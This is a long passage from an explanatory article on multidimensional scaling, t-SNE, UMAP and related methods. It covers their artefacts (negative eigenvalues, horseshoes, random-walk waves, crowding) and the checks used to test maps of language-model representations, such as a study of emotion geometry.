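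One of their numerical examples has four items with distances 3, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 2, and an eigenvalue of about −0.597. These are the distances by road between a junction and three towns at the ends of roads 2, 1 and 2 miles long. The towns are 3, 3 and 4 miles apart, so they form a triangle, and the junction would have to lie on all three sides at once, which is impossible. Distances measured through a family tree or a hierarchy of categories have the same structure, so they will generally produce negative eigenvalues too.

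Sometimes a negative eigenvalue comes from the choice of distance rather than the arrangement of the points. The cosine distance between neighbouring seasons on the circle is 1 − cos 90° = 1, and between opposite seasons it is 1 − cos 180° = 2. These match the step counts, so classical MDS again gives an eigenvalue of −1, even though the four points fit perfectly on a flat circle. This happens because cosine distance between vectors of length 1 is already half the squared Euclidean distance, and classical MDS squares it again. Doubling each cosine distance and taking the square root gives the Euclidean distances, √2 and 2, which produce no negative eigenvalue.

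Noise can also produce negative eigenvalues, particularly with cross-validated squared distances, some of which may be negative. (These distances are already squared, so they should not be squared again before double-centring.) An eigenvalue of −0.01 can probably be ignored when the largest is 50. In the seasons example, the negative eigenvalue is half as large as the largest positive eigenvalue, so the flat map must distort some distances badly.

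The standard practice is to drop the negative eigenvalues and continue. But the derivation of B assumed real points, so it isn't obvious that B is still a sensible matrix when no such points exist. The dissimilarities alone don't determine the diagonal of B, so infinitely many symmetric matrices are compatible with them. De las Heras Santos and colleagues prove that the double-centred matrix is the smallest of these, or tied for smallest, under a family of standard measures of a matrix's size, whether or not the distances fit real points. This is a reason to start from B, but it doesn't make the resulting map any more accurate.

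Dropping the negative eigenvalues can lengthen distances but never shorten them, because each squared distance is a sum with one term per eigenvalue, and the terms for negative eigenvalues are negative or zero. Dropping positive eigenvalues has the opposite effect. For the step counts, the two positive axes contribute 2 to the squared distance between neighbouring seasons and the negative axis subtracts 1, leaving the correct total of 1. Without the negative axis, neighbours end up √2 apart instead of 1.

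A flat map usually leaves out both positive and negative eigenvalues. The errors from these omissions partly cancel, so adding a dimension can make the map worse. Tsang and Pereira (2014) prove in *Taking all positive eigenvectors is suboptimal in classical multidimensional scaling* that discarding some positive eigenvalues can reduce the error in the distances.

A circle shows how large the effect can be. *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces* (Adams, Blumstein and Kassab, 2019) extends the seasons example to a whole circle of radius 1, with distances measured along the circumference. The positive eigenvalues are 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on, the negative ones are −1/4, −1/16 and so on, and each occurs twice. The flat map is still a circle, but √2 times too large. Two points a quarter of the way round from each other should be 1.57 apart, but they are 2.00 apart on the flat map and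 2.22 apart with all of the infinitely many positive axes. Over all pairs of points, the total squared error relative to the squared distances rises from 0.027 on the flat map to 0.10 with every positive axis.

### Minimising stress

Classical MDS makes the errors in the inner products as small as possible, a quantity known as *strain*. People looking at a map care about the distances, and a map with the least strain doesn't necessarily have the most accurate distances. *Metric MDS* works on the distances directly, by moving the points until a measure of mismatch, the *stress*, is as low as it can get. If δᵢⱼ is the distance in the table and dᵢⱼ the distance on the map, the normalised squared stress is

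Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ δᵢⱼ²

with both sums running over all pairs. For the step counts, the classical map puts opposite seasons 2 apart, which is correct, and the four neighbouring pairs √2 apart instead of 1. Each of those pairs is off by 0.414, so the squared errors add up to 0.686. The squared distances in the table add up to 12, so the stress is about 0.057.

Some programs report the square root of this figure, 0.24 here. Others divide by the squared distances on the map, which gives 0.043, or 0.21 after taking the square root. All four numbers describe the same map, so it helps to check which formula each paper used before comparing their stress values.

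Shrinking the square to 85% of its size improves the map without changing its shape. Neighbours are then 1.21 apart and opposite seasons 1.71 apart. The distance between opposite seasons is now wrong too, but the stress has halved to 0.029.

There is no formula that gives the lowest-stress map directly. Kruskal recommended moving the points a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the stress fastest. In 1977 the statistician Jan de Leeuw introduced a more reliable method, *majorisation*. Stress is a complicated function of the positions because each distance contains a square root. De Leeuw's method replaces it with a simpler, bowl-shaped function that equals the stress at the current positions and is at least as large everywhere else. The computer moves the points to the bottom of the bowl, which is easy to calculate. This step never increases the stress, because the stress at the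 new positions is at most the height of the bowl there, which is at most the previous stress. The computer then repeats the process from the new positions until the stress stops falling.

When all pairs count equally, each step moves every item to the average of its current position and one position for each other item. Each of these other positions is where the item would be if it moved along the line between the two items until their distance was right. Starting from the classical map, spring is at (1, 0). Correcting its distance to summer would put it at (0.71, 0.29), and correcting its distance to winter would put it at (0.71, −0.29). Its distance to autumn is already right, so the third position is (1, 0). Averaging these three with the current position moves spring to (0.85, 0). The other seasons move inwards by the same amount. This single step produces the smaller square, and further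 steps change nothing.

The final map depends on the starting positions. Suppose the seasons start on a straight line in the order spring, summer, winter, autumn. Every position in the average then lies on that line, so the seasons never leave it. They settle at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 with a stress of 0.167, almost six times that of the square. Software can avoid most such poor results by starting from the classical map or by trying many random starts and keeping the result with the lowest stress.

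Stress can also include a weight for each pair. A pair with no rating gets a weight of zero, and pairs with noisy distances get less weight than pairs with reliable ones. Basic classical MDS needs a distance for every pair.

### Keeping only the order

A rating of 8 and a rating of 4 are both just answers on a scale, and nothing guarantees that one means twice as much similarity as the other. *Non-metric MDS*, Shepard and Kruskal's rank-order version, therefore looks for positions and a rising (or at least never falling) function *f* that together minimise

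√( Σ (f(δᵢⱼ) − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

The computer alternates between two steps. It first keeps the points fixed and finds the best *f* by *isotonic regression*, which averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order. If three pairs, from most to least similar, are 1, 3 and 2 apart on the map, the last two distances are in the wrong order, so both are replaced by their average and the targets become 1, 2.5 and 2.5. The computer then keeps the targets fixed and moves the points so that their distances match the targets better. Without the denominator, it could get a perfect fit by putting all the items in one place and setting *f* to zero.

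The square now has a stress of zero for both tables of seasons, since neighbours are closer than opposite seasons in both. Non-metric MDS therefore avoids the problem of negative eigenvalues, and it gives the same result with cosine distance, its square root or any other measure that keeps the distances in the same order.

Because non-metric MDS uses only the order of the dissimilarities, a few items hardly constrain the map. For the seasons, the order shows only that neighbours are closer than opposites. A rectangle with sides of 1 and 1.2 satisfies that as well as a square does, because its diagonals are 1.56, as long as the program lets equal dissimilarities become unequal on the map. With hundreds of items, as in the rock study, the many comparisons leave the positions little freedom. Much larger sets are difficult to compute. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*,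 a review by participants in a research seminar on these methods, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note that there is no known version of non-metric MDS that scales well.

### Distances along a curve

If the items lie along a bent curve, such as a horseshoe, the Euclidean distance between its ends is measured straight across the gap. *Isomap*, which Tenenbaum and colleagues published in 2000, measures along the curve instead:

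1. Link each item to its nearest neighbours, for example the five closest.
2. Take the length of the shortest path through these links as the distance between two items. This approximates the geodesic distance.
3. Apply classical MDS to the new distances.

If four items lie along a horseshoe with links of length 1 between neighbours, the path lengths between items are 1, 2 and 3. Four evenly spaced points on a line have exactly these distances, so B has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 5, and Isomap places the items on a straight line.

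Now suppose noise brings the two ends close enough for the first step to link them, again with a length of 1. The path between the ends drops from 3 to 1, and the table now matches the step counts of the seasons. One wrong link has changed the eigenvalues from 5, 0, 0, 0 to 2, 2, 0, −1 and the line into a ring. de Bodt and colleagues say that such shortcuts make Isomap sensitive to noise in high-dimensional data. They describe a newer method, PHATE, that depends less on single links because it compares items by random walks over the graph. With too few links, the graph may split into separate pieces with no path between them.

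Isomap also helps little if the items really do form a flat ring. Straight-line distances recover the arrangement of the four seasons exactly, while path distances around the ring produce the negative eigenvalue again. Both give a circular flat map, but Isomap's is larger and its relative distances are wrong.

### t-SNE and UMAP

Maps of thousands of items usually come from t-SNE or UMAP, because a plane has too little room for many dissimilar items. At most three points can all be equally far from each other in a plane, compared with 1,001 in a thousand dimensions. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes the resulting *crowding problem*, in which groups that are separate in many dimensions overlap in two.

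de Bodt and colleagues show this with 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors with 768 coordinates. The distances were all rather similar, and the first two PCA axes covered less than 7% of the variation. PCA and MDS both produced a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP produced clear clusters for topics such as mathematics and video games.

t-SNE achieves this by giving up on distances and keeping neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation. For each item *i*, it turns the distances into a set of probabilities,

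p(*j* | *i*) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where *k* runs over all the other items. Close items get a high probability and distant ones almost none. The width σᵢ is different for each item, and the computer sets it so that the probabilities spread over roughly the same number of neighbours everywhere. The user chooses this number, the *perplexity*. Averaging p(*j* | *i*) and p(*i* | *j*) and dividing by the number of items gives one value Pᵢⱼ for each pair.

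On the map, the corresponding value Qᵢⱼ is 1/(1 + squared map distance), divided by the sum of this quantity over all pairs. It falls off more slowly than the exponential, which lets moderately distant items drift further apart and relieves the crowding. The computer then moves the points to minimise

Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

Neighbours with a large Pᵢⱼ add a lot to this sum if the map puts them far apart, but a pair with a Pᵢⱼ near zero adds almost nothing wherever the map puts them. Only the sum in the denominator of Q pushes such items apart, and that sum hardly changes when two well-separated clusters move further apart.

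UMAP also keeps neighbours together. De Bodt and colleagues describe both methods as systems of forces in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP has stronger attraction, so its clusters are tighter and the gaps around them look cleaner. Neither method sets a target for the distance between two clusters, so a gap twice as wide as another doesn't mean the activations are twice as far apart.

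Bergam and colleagues prove this for t-SNE. Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies every exponential in the formula for p(*j* | *i*) by exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²). This factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities and the possible maps stay the same. Suppose items are 1 apart within each of two clusters and 3 apart between them. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 31.64 and 31.76, which differ by only 0.4%, but t-SNE still draws the same two separate clusters.

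Because of this invariance, t-SNE removes the roughly constant amount that equal noise adds to every squared distance. But the map can't show how large the remaining difference is compared with the noise, which an auditor would want to know before relying on the map. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with measurements of 2,638 cells by building an "impostor" dataset that had much weaker clusters but practically the same t-SNE map. They also got strikingly different maps from 200 equidistant points by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%. A t-SNE map also can't place an outlier very far from all the other points, however extreme it is in the data.

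Clusters on a t-SNE map can be real. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. This is compatible with the result of Bergam and colleagues, because strong clusters produce islands on the map and weak ones can too. de Bodt and colleagues give an example where losing intermediate positions matters. In t-SNE and UMAP maps of 3,450 human genomes, someone whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two, while PCA shows more gradual variation.

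Gaps in the map can also cause errors when a program uses the map as data. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) sort mathematics problems into types for training a language model. They take the model's activations for each problem, reduce them with PCA while keeping 95% of the variation, apply UMAP, and run a clustering program on the result. But to decide whether a group needs splitting further, they also test its structure on the PCA coordinates, before UMAP has changed the distances. This is a sensible precaution, since de Bodt and colleagues think clustering on UMAP output needs more validation. For a small set such as twelve months, where the distances themselves matter, it's hard to see a reason to prefer t-SNE or UMAP over MDS.

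### Axes that mean something

None of these methods explains *why* two items are close. A dog may be nearer to a cow than to a car because both are alive, because both are natural or because of their shape, and the axes of an MDS map don't settle the question, since any rotation fits the distances equally well. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, try to find axes that do. Their method, SRF, starts from a table S of similarities and looks for a table W, with a row for each item and a column for each dimension, such that

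S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative numbers in W

Classical MDS also finds coordinates whose inner products match a table, but SRF doesn't allow negative coordinates, which rules out most rotations. Suppose a dog scores (1, 0) on "animal" and "flies", a robin (1, 1) and a plane (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees keeps all the inner products but moves the dog to (0.71, −0.71), which SRF doesn't allow. The only other solution SRF allows in this example swaps the two columns. Because no coordinate is negative, each dimension can only add to the similarity between items, so it tends to pick out a group of items with something in common.

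To choose the number of dimensions, Mahner and colleagues hide some of the similarities, fit W to the rest and keep the number that best predicts the hidden ones. SRF uses only a sparse selection of the similarities at this stage because the entries of a similarity table depend on each other. If too many were visible, they would nearly determine the hidden ones, and the test would favour too many dimensions. The fit skips missing entries, so the method also works on incomplete tables.

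SRF found between 2 and 268 dimensions per dataset across human judgements, word associations, brain recordings and the activations of CLIP, a network trained on images and text. These dimensions accounted for a median of 88% of the variation in similarity in the datasets with nearly complete tables. CLIP's dimensions included colour and whether the object was alive. In a dataset of 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three objects, 35 dimensions predicted new choices with 63.97% accuracy. An earlier model built specifically for such choices reached 64.12% with 66 dimensions, and people agreed with each other 67.67% of the time.

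Mahner and colleagues also report that SRF detects a known property in noisy data more reliably than RSA. RSA compares the property with the whole similarity table, where other properties and noise weaken the match, while SRF compares it with only the best-matching dimension. The advantage is probably real, but the simulations favoured SRF. The simulated similarities came from adding up non-negative properties, as SRF assumes, and the number of dimensions was set to the correct value in advance.

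Network activations usually contain negative numbers, so Mahner and colleagues first convert distances into similarities with exp(−d²/2σ²), setting σ to 0.4 times the median distance. Two items at the median distance then have a similarity of 0.04, and two items twice as far apart have practically none. SRF's dimensions therefore mostly describe what close items have in common and, like a t-SNE map, contain little about how distant groups are arranged.

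People still name the dimensions by looking at the highest-scoring items and deciding what they share. Repeated runs from random starting points gave similar dimensions, with an average reliability above 0.82 in every dataset, so the dimensions are unlikely to be accidents of a single run. But Mahner and colleagues warn that if researchers choose too many dimensions, the extra ones may fit noise and still look meaningful.

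## Checking the fit, the number of dimensions and the artefacts

A mapping program will draw a map from any table of distances, even one of random numbers, and the result seldom looks random. Some checks measure how well the map preserves the distances in the table. Others compare the map with what chance or the method itself would produce.

### Eigenvalues and the participation ratio

The first check is to look at the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which classical MDS has already computed. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates on its axis, so the sum of the first two divided by the total gives the share of the spread that a two-dimensional map keeps. The map is a good summary if the first two eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. If the eigenvalues decline gradually, the third axis matters almost as much as the second, and the only reason to leave it out is to fit the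 map on a page.

The *participation ratio* turns the whole list into one number, an effective count of dimensions:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The participation ratio is 16/8 = 2 for the four seasons on a circle, whose eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. For eigenvalues of 6, 2, 1 and 1 it is 100/42, or about 2.4, though the items spread along four axes. A tiny fifth eigenvalue would raise the number of nonzero eigenvalues from four to five but hardly change the ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a number of the largest eigenvalues equal to the ratio typically covered 70 to 80% of the variance.

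### Why small samples look low-dimensional

A participation ratio computed from a small sample of items is too low, partly because *n* items can't need more than *n* − 1 dimensions. But the bias is large even well below that limit.

To see why, write the ratio in terms of the Gram matrix. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries. Suppose every centred activation vector has length 1 and the full population of inputs has a participation ratio of γ. The squared inner product of two different items then averages 1/γ, but the inner product of an item with itself is always 1. Of the *n*² entries, *n* are of this kind, so the average squared entry is about 1/*n* + 1/γ instead of 1/γ. The same thing happens with units if a researcher records only some of them. For *P* items and *Q* units, Chun and colleagues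 get

1/estimate ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/γ

which holds when all three numbers are large and the vectors have similar lengths. With a true value of 50 and a layer of 4,096 units, 200 items give an estimate of about 40, and 20 items give about 14.

The corrected estimator leaves out the terms in which the same item or the same unit occurs twice. Centring brings in products of up to four items, so the estimator needs at least four items. Its numerator and denominator are right on average, and dividing one by the other leaves only a small bias. On simulated data with a true value of 50, the estimator came close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. On recordings from the visual areas of mice, monkeys and people, its value hardly changed with the number of images or neurons.

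Chun and colleagues also tried the corrected estimate on Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Correcting for the sample of sentences made a large difference, but correcting for units made almost none, because all 4,096 units were available. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low in every layer, though it still rose towards the middle layers and fell again. The ordinary estimate may therefore be good enough for comparing layers on the same items, but not for comparing a study of 20 items with one of 200.

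Noise usually has the opposite effect, because it spreads the vectors in directions unrelated to the items. Given two independent measurements of every item, the estimator can correct for noise too, in the same way that cross-validated distances do.

The correction makes sense only if the items are a sample from a larger set, as sentences are. The twelve months are already the whole set, so the participation ratio of their twelve points needs no correction. A list of twenty emotions is an intermediate case.

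### Stress, distance plots and neighbours

Another way to choose the number of dimensions is to compute the lowest-stress map in one dimension, then two, then three, and plot the stress. For the seasons with step counts as distances, the stress is 0.167 on a line and 0.029 in both two and three dimensions. The curve bends sharply at two, which is the usual sign to stop. The stress never reaches zero, because no points have exactly those distances in any number of dimensions. Real data rarely give such a clear bend, because each added dimension fits a little more of the noise and the stress keeps falling slowly.

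Stress averages over all pairs, so it can be low even when a few pairs are badly distorted. A *Shepard diagram* plots each pair of items as a point, with the original distance on the horizontal axis and the map distance on the vertical axis. In a perfect map, all the points lie on the diagonal. In a PCA map, they lie on or below it, and the points far below are pairs that look much closer than they are. The diagram also shows when the original distances are nearly all the same. If they all lie between 0.9 and 1 while the map distances run from nearly 0 to 1, the points form a vertical stripe, and most of the contrast on the map comes from forcing the items into a plane.

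For maps that keep only neighbours, such as those from UMAP, a more suitable measure is *trustworthiness*:

T(*k*) = 1 − 2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1)) × Σ (rᵢ(*j*) − *k*)

The sum runs over false neighbours, which are items *j* that are among the *k* nearest to *i* on the map but not in the original distances. The rank rᵢ(*j*) is *j*'s position when items are ordered by their original distance from *i*, nearest first. For 20 items and three neighbours, the factor in front of the sum is 1/900, so a false neighbour that is really the twelfth nearest lowers the score by 9/900, or 0.01. A random arrangement scores about 0.52 here, so a score of 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds. Trustworthiness also does not count true neighbours that the map has separated.

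None of these numbers shows whether a map means anything. A *permutation test* can check whether a map resembles something else, such as human ratings of the same items, more closely than expected by chance. The computer measures how well the map matches the ratings, then shuffles the item labels and measures again, a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that match at least as well as the real labels, counting the real labels as one of the shuffles. Shuffling labels is safer than applying a standard formula to the list of pairs, because standard formulas assume the pairs are independent. With twenty items, each item appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

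### A map of emotions in three language models

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used most of these checks to test whether language models arrange emotions the way psychologists do. A common psychological model has two axes, *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is) and *arousal* (how activated the person feels). Very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be more activating than mild ones, so human ratings form a rough V with neutral at the bottom.

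The items came from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Choi and Weber asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to pick the emotion in each comment from a shuffled list, and later repeated the study with the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Gemma agreed with the human label only 19.4% of the time, Mistral 13.7% and LLaMA 21.3%. The maps use only comments where the model matched the human label, and only emotions with at least 100 such comments, which left 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral. This selection probably favours comments with an obvious emotional word, such as "thanks" for gratitude.

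For each comment and layer, the activations were averaged over all positions. The distance between two emotions was the accuracy, on held-out comments, of a classifier trained to tell them apart. Classical MDS then gave one two-dimensional map per layer. The emotions formed a V, with positive ones on one side, negative ones on the other and neutral near the point.

To test this, Choi and Weber used human valence and arousal ratings from ANEW, a standard word list that covers 17 of the 28 categories. They fitted each map to the ratings by Procrustes alignment, measured how much of the variation in the ratings the fitted map reproduced, and compared the result with those from 2,000 shuffles of the labels.

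| | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 42 | 32 | 80 |
| Significant match, classical MDS | 36 | 17 | 34 |
| Significant match, UMAP | 41 | 10 | 34 |

With a 5% threshold, chance would give about two significant layers in each of the smaller models and four in LLaMA. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 36 significant layers are much weaker evidence than 36 independent results would be. But the match appears in three models, and in Mistral it includes all of the last 14 layers. Choi and Weber repeated the test with cosine distances between the average activations for each emotion, and again found significant matches across the layers.

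The flat maps therefore contain something real. Yet the participation ratio was about 17 in Gemma, where the maximum for 20 emotions is 19, and between 9 and 14 in Mistral, where the maximum is 15. In another permutation test, Choi and Weber shuffled the distances and looked at the ratio between successive eigenvalues. The first eigenvalue stood out from the second in 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. They interpret this as one recurring prominent axis, probably valence, and explicitly don't claim that the emotions lie in a low-dimensional space. The test is weak evidence for valence in particular, because a shuffled table of distances has no structure and almost any grouping of the emotions could beat it.

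They also compared classical MDS with Isomap, which measures distances through a graph of neighbours. Isomap changed trustworthiness by less than 0.03 except when the map had a single dimension, where it raised the median by 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. Unrolling a V onto a line would have this effect, because a straight projection in the wrong direction puts items from the V's two arms on top of each other. The comparison slightly favours Isomap, because the researchers picked the number of neighbours that gave it the best score.

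When a model got a comment's emotion wrong, its activations tended to lie near the classifier's boundary between the correct emotion and the one the model chose. Choi and Weber used the distances to these boundaries to predict whether a model's answer was right. Their predictions were correct in 77.6% of cases for Gemma, against 69.4% for always guessing the more common outcome. The figures were 85.7% against 82.2% for Mistral and 80.1% against 75.6% for LLaMA. The improvement is modest, and it depends only on the classifiers, not on the map.

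### Two meaningful axes among nineteen

A flat map can match human ratings even when the participation ratio is 17, because the ratio takes in every axis and the comparison with the ratings uses only two. Suppose the 20 emotions have eigenvalues of 2.5, 1.8 and then seventeen of exactly 1. They add up to 21.3 and their squares to 26.49, so the participation ratio is 21.3²/26.49, or 17.1. If the first axis is valence and the second is arousal, the flat map can match the ratings perfectly while keeping only 20% of the spread. The participation ratio would be the same whether the other 80% was noise, differences in topic between angry and grateful comments, or distinctions between emotions that have nothing to do with valence or arousal.

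Another problem is that the choice of distance may have produced the 17. If every pair of items is the same distance *d* apart, the items form a *regular simplex*, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle to more dimensions. Double-centring then gives *n* − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, all equal to *d*²/2, so the participation ratio is *n* − 1, which is 19 for any 20 equidistant items.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and Gemma's mean accuracy was above 90% in every layer, so the distances had little room to differ. If the accuracies averaged 93% and scattered randomly around that by four percentage points, the participation ratio would be about 17. The small test sets could produce this much scatter. Gemma's rarest emotion had 101 usable comments, so a balanced pair that included it had 202, and a fifth of those, about 40, were used for testing. An accuracy of 93% measured on 40 comments has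 a standard error of four points. Pairs of common emotions had far more comments and less noise. Any twenty categories of comment that a classifier can easily separate, such as twenty hobbies, would probably give a similar participation ratio.

The map therefore reflects small deviations from equality. The permutation test indicates that these deviations aren't all due to chance, since chance alone wouldn't align them with human ratings in most of the layers.

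Nearly equal distances can also make data look curved. Choi and Weber report that, for the middle 80% of pairs, path distances through the neighbour graph were 1.00 to 1.80 times the straight-line distances in Gemma and 0.80 to 1.42 times in Mistral. They describe this as modest nonlinearity. But if all points are equally far apart, linked pairs have a ratio of 1 and pairs two links apart have a ratio of 2, even though there is no curved surface. A path can't be shorter than a straight line, so the ratios below 1 must come from distances that are inconsistent with one another.

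### Straight lines that come out bent

MDS can also produce a V from items that lie on a straight line, if the distance measure levels off for dissimilar items. Suppose B is midway between A and C, at a distance of 1 from each. The distance from A to C should be 2. If the measure gives 1.5 instead, the three distances form a triangle, and B ends up 0.66 away from the line between A and C. A longer row of items bends in the same way into an arch, which statisticians call a *horseshoe*.

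Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found the horseshoe pattern in voting records from the United States House of Representatives. They took the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of 669 roll calls in 2005 and calculated *d*, the share of votes on which each pair disagreed. They trusted small values of *d* more than large ones, so they used 1 − exp(−*d*) as the distance, which is close to *d* when *d* is small and levels off as *d* grows. The three-dimensional map showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

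They then worked out what the method does to evenly spaced items on a line. If *x* is an item's position from 0 to 1, its coordinates on the first two axes are approximately proportional to

sin(3.67(*x* − ½)) and cos(6.39(*x* − ½))

The first coordinate mostly rises along the line, and the second is high in the middle and low at both ends, so they trace an arch. The first coordinate is a sine that peaks shortly before the end of the line, which makes the tips of the horseshoe curl inwards. The items at the ends of the line are therefore not the furthest out on the first axis. The eigenvalues are about 0.07 and 0.02, so the second axis looks substantial even though the items differ in only one way.

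The bend in a horseshoe has no meaning of its own, but the order of the items along it can still be correct. In the voting data, the order mostly agreed with the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action, a group that scores members by how often they take the liberal side. One exception involved two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, who had each taken the liberal side on 3 of the group's 20 chosen votes but never on the same one. The group gave them the same score, while Diaconis and colleagues found them far apart in the order, at 248th and 373rd.

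Many measures that researchers use for neural networks level off, including classifier accuracy, the similarities in SRF, and Hellinger distance, which reaches its maximum of 1 once two sets of outputs no longer overlap.

Suppose a model represented only the valence of emotions. Classifier accuracy would level off for pairs of emotions with very different valence, so MDS would bend the line into an arch with neutral in the middle. Human ratings have the same V shape because people report more arousal at both extremes of valence. The arch would therefore match the ratings on both axes, even though the model did not represent arousal. Choi and Weber also found a V in brain recordings of 123 people watching emotional videos, but they again derived the distances from classifier accuracy, so that V could be the same artefact.

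The check with cosine distance counts somewhat against this explanation, because the prompts share most of their text and the distances are probably small and far from any ceiling. But a map can match the ratings significantly on valence alone, so the check doesn't settle whether the second axis is arousal. A better test would compare emotions with similar valence but different arousal, such as anger and sadness. Both are unpleasant, but anger is much higher in arousal. If the second axis separates such pairs correctly after allowing for valence, it isn't just the bend.

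### Waves from random walks

Data with an order in time produce similar shapes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes each step in a new random direction. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the point's positions at two moments is proportional to the number of steps between them. After 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps of length 1, the point is about 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2 from its start. The distance grows more and more slowly, and the path bends for the same reason as the row of items in a horseshoe.

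Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove that the *k*th principal component of a long walk of *n* steps is the cosine wave cos(π*kt*/*n*), where *t* is the step number, and accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance. The first component therefore accounts for 61% and the second for 15%. Since cos 2θ = 2cos² θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives an exact parabola. Other pairs of components give more complicated loops that are just as smooth. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

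The walk hardly ever uses the same direction twice, but a clean parabola covering 76% of the variance would probably make the data look simple. The participation ratio is also low, at exactly 2.5 for eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. So the participation ratio can be low for pure noise that accumulates over time, even though it can be high for a model with one neat axis of meaning.

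They were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, which researchers had used to picture how training proceeds. For a small linear model and for the image classifier ResNet-50, the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. The same caution applies to activations from successive words in a text, successive checkpoints of a model, or any ordered items where each resembles the last.

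Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss a related result by Maxwell Shinn, who showed that PCA finds oscillations in signals that don't oscillate. This happens if the signals are smooth or have the same brief shape at different times. PCA also produces waves from photographs, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. More flexible methods can have the same problem. Dyer and Kording cite work in which jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in brain activity, found them where none existed.

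A good control is to run the same analysis on simulated random walks or smooth noise, with as many steps as the real data and about the same smoothness. If the simulated maps look like the real one, its shape shows only that the data change gradually.

### Clusters that depend on the settings

UMAP's clusters depend on how many neighbours the user sets for each item. A small number can break a continuous band of items into islands, and a large number can merge real islands. In the emotion study, Choi and Weber tried every setting from 3 to 12 neighbours in each layer and kept the one with the highest trustworthiness. They didn't use the human ratings to choose, so the choice can't have inflated the match with them. Switching from classical MDS to UMAP raised the number of significant layers from 36 to 41 in Gemma but lowered it from 17 to 10 in Mistral.

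It is sensible to check whether a cluster in the map is also present in the original activations. McKenzie and colleagues run such a test before UMAP. They stop splitting a group of mathematics problems if its points form one connected piece in a graph of near neighbours and have few local dimensions. They estimate the number of dimensions with TwoNN, which uses each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimates the number of dimensions in noisy data, so a noisy but uniform group might fail the test and be open to further splitting. The test itself therefore needs to be checked on data with known structure.

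### Findings that nothing could contradict

Some claims are too weak to test. A paper might conclude that a model's representations of some items "lie on a two-dimensional surface", with distances measured along the surface. Liu, Li and Li (2026), in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds*, prove that this is true of any finite set of items whose distances obey the triangle inequality. However small an error you choose, some smooth closed surface in ordinary three-dimensional space reproduces every distance to within that proportion.

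The construction joins every pair of items by a wire as long as the distance between them, bent so that no wires cross. The surface is the outside of a thin tube wrapped around the whole network of wires. The shortest route along the surface between two items follows the wires almost exactly. For *n* items and *m* wires, the surface has *m* − *n* + 1 handles, each like the handle of a mug. Twenty items with all 190 pairs joined give 171 handles.

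The error can't always be zero. For example, suppose three towns are connected only by roads that meet at a central junction. The shortest route between any two towns runs straight through the junction, so each road would have to leave the junction in the opposite direction to both of the others, which is impossible on a smooth surface.

So a claim about a surface excludes nothing unless it restricts the surface in some way. Liu and colleagues point to statistical tests that limit the surface's total size and how sharply it may bend or how close it may come to touching itself. Naming a particular shape in advance, such as a circle, restricts it much more.

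A control experiment served the same purpose in research on concept geometry in language models. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors that Gemma-2B uses to score each possible next word. They reported that hierarchies appear as right angles, so that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". They also reported that categories such as kinds of animal form simplices.

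In *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories made of random words and got the same right angles and simplices. They got the same result after replacing the model's word vectors with random, untrained ones. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

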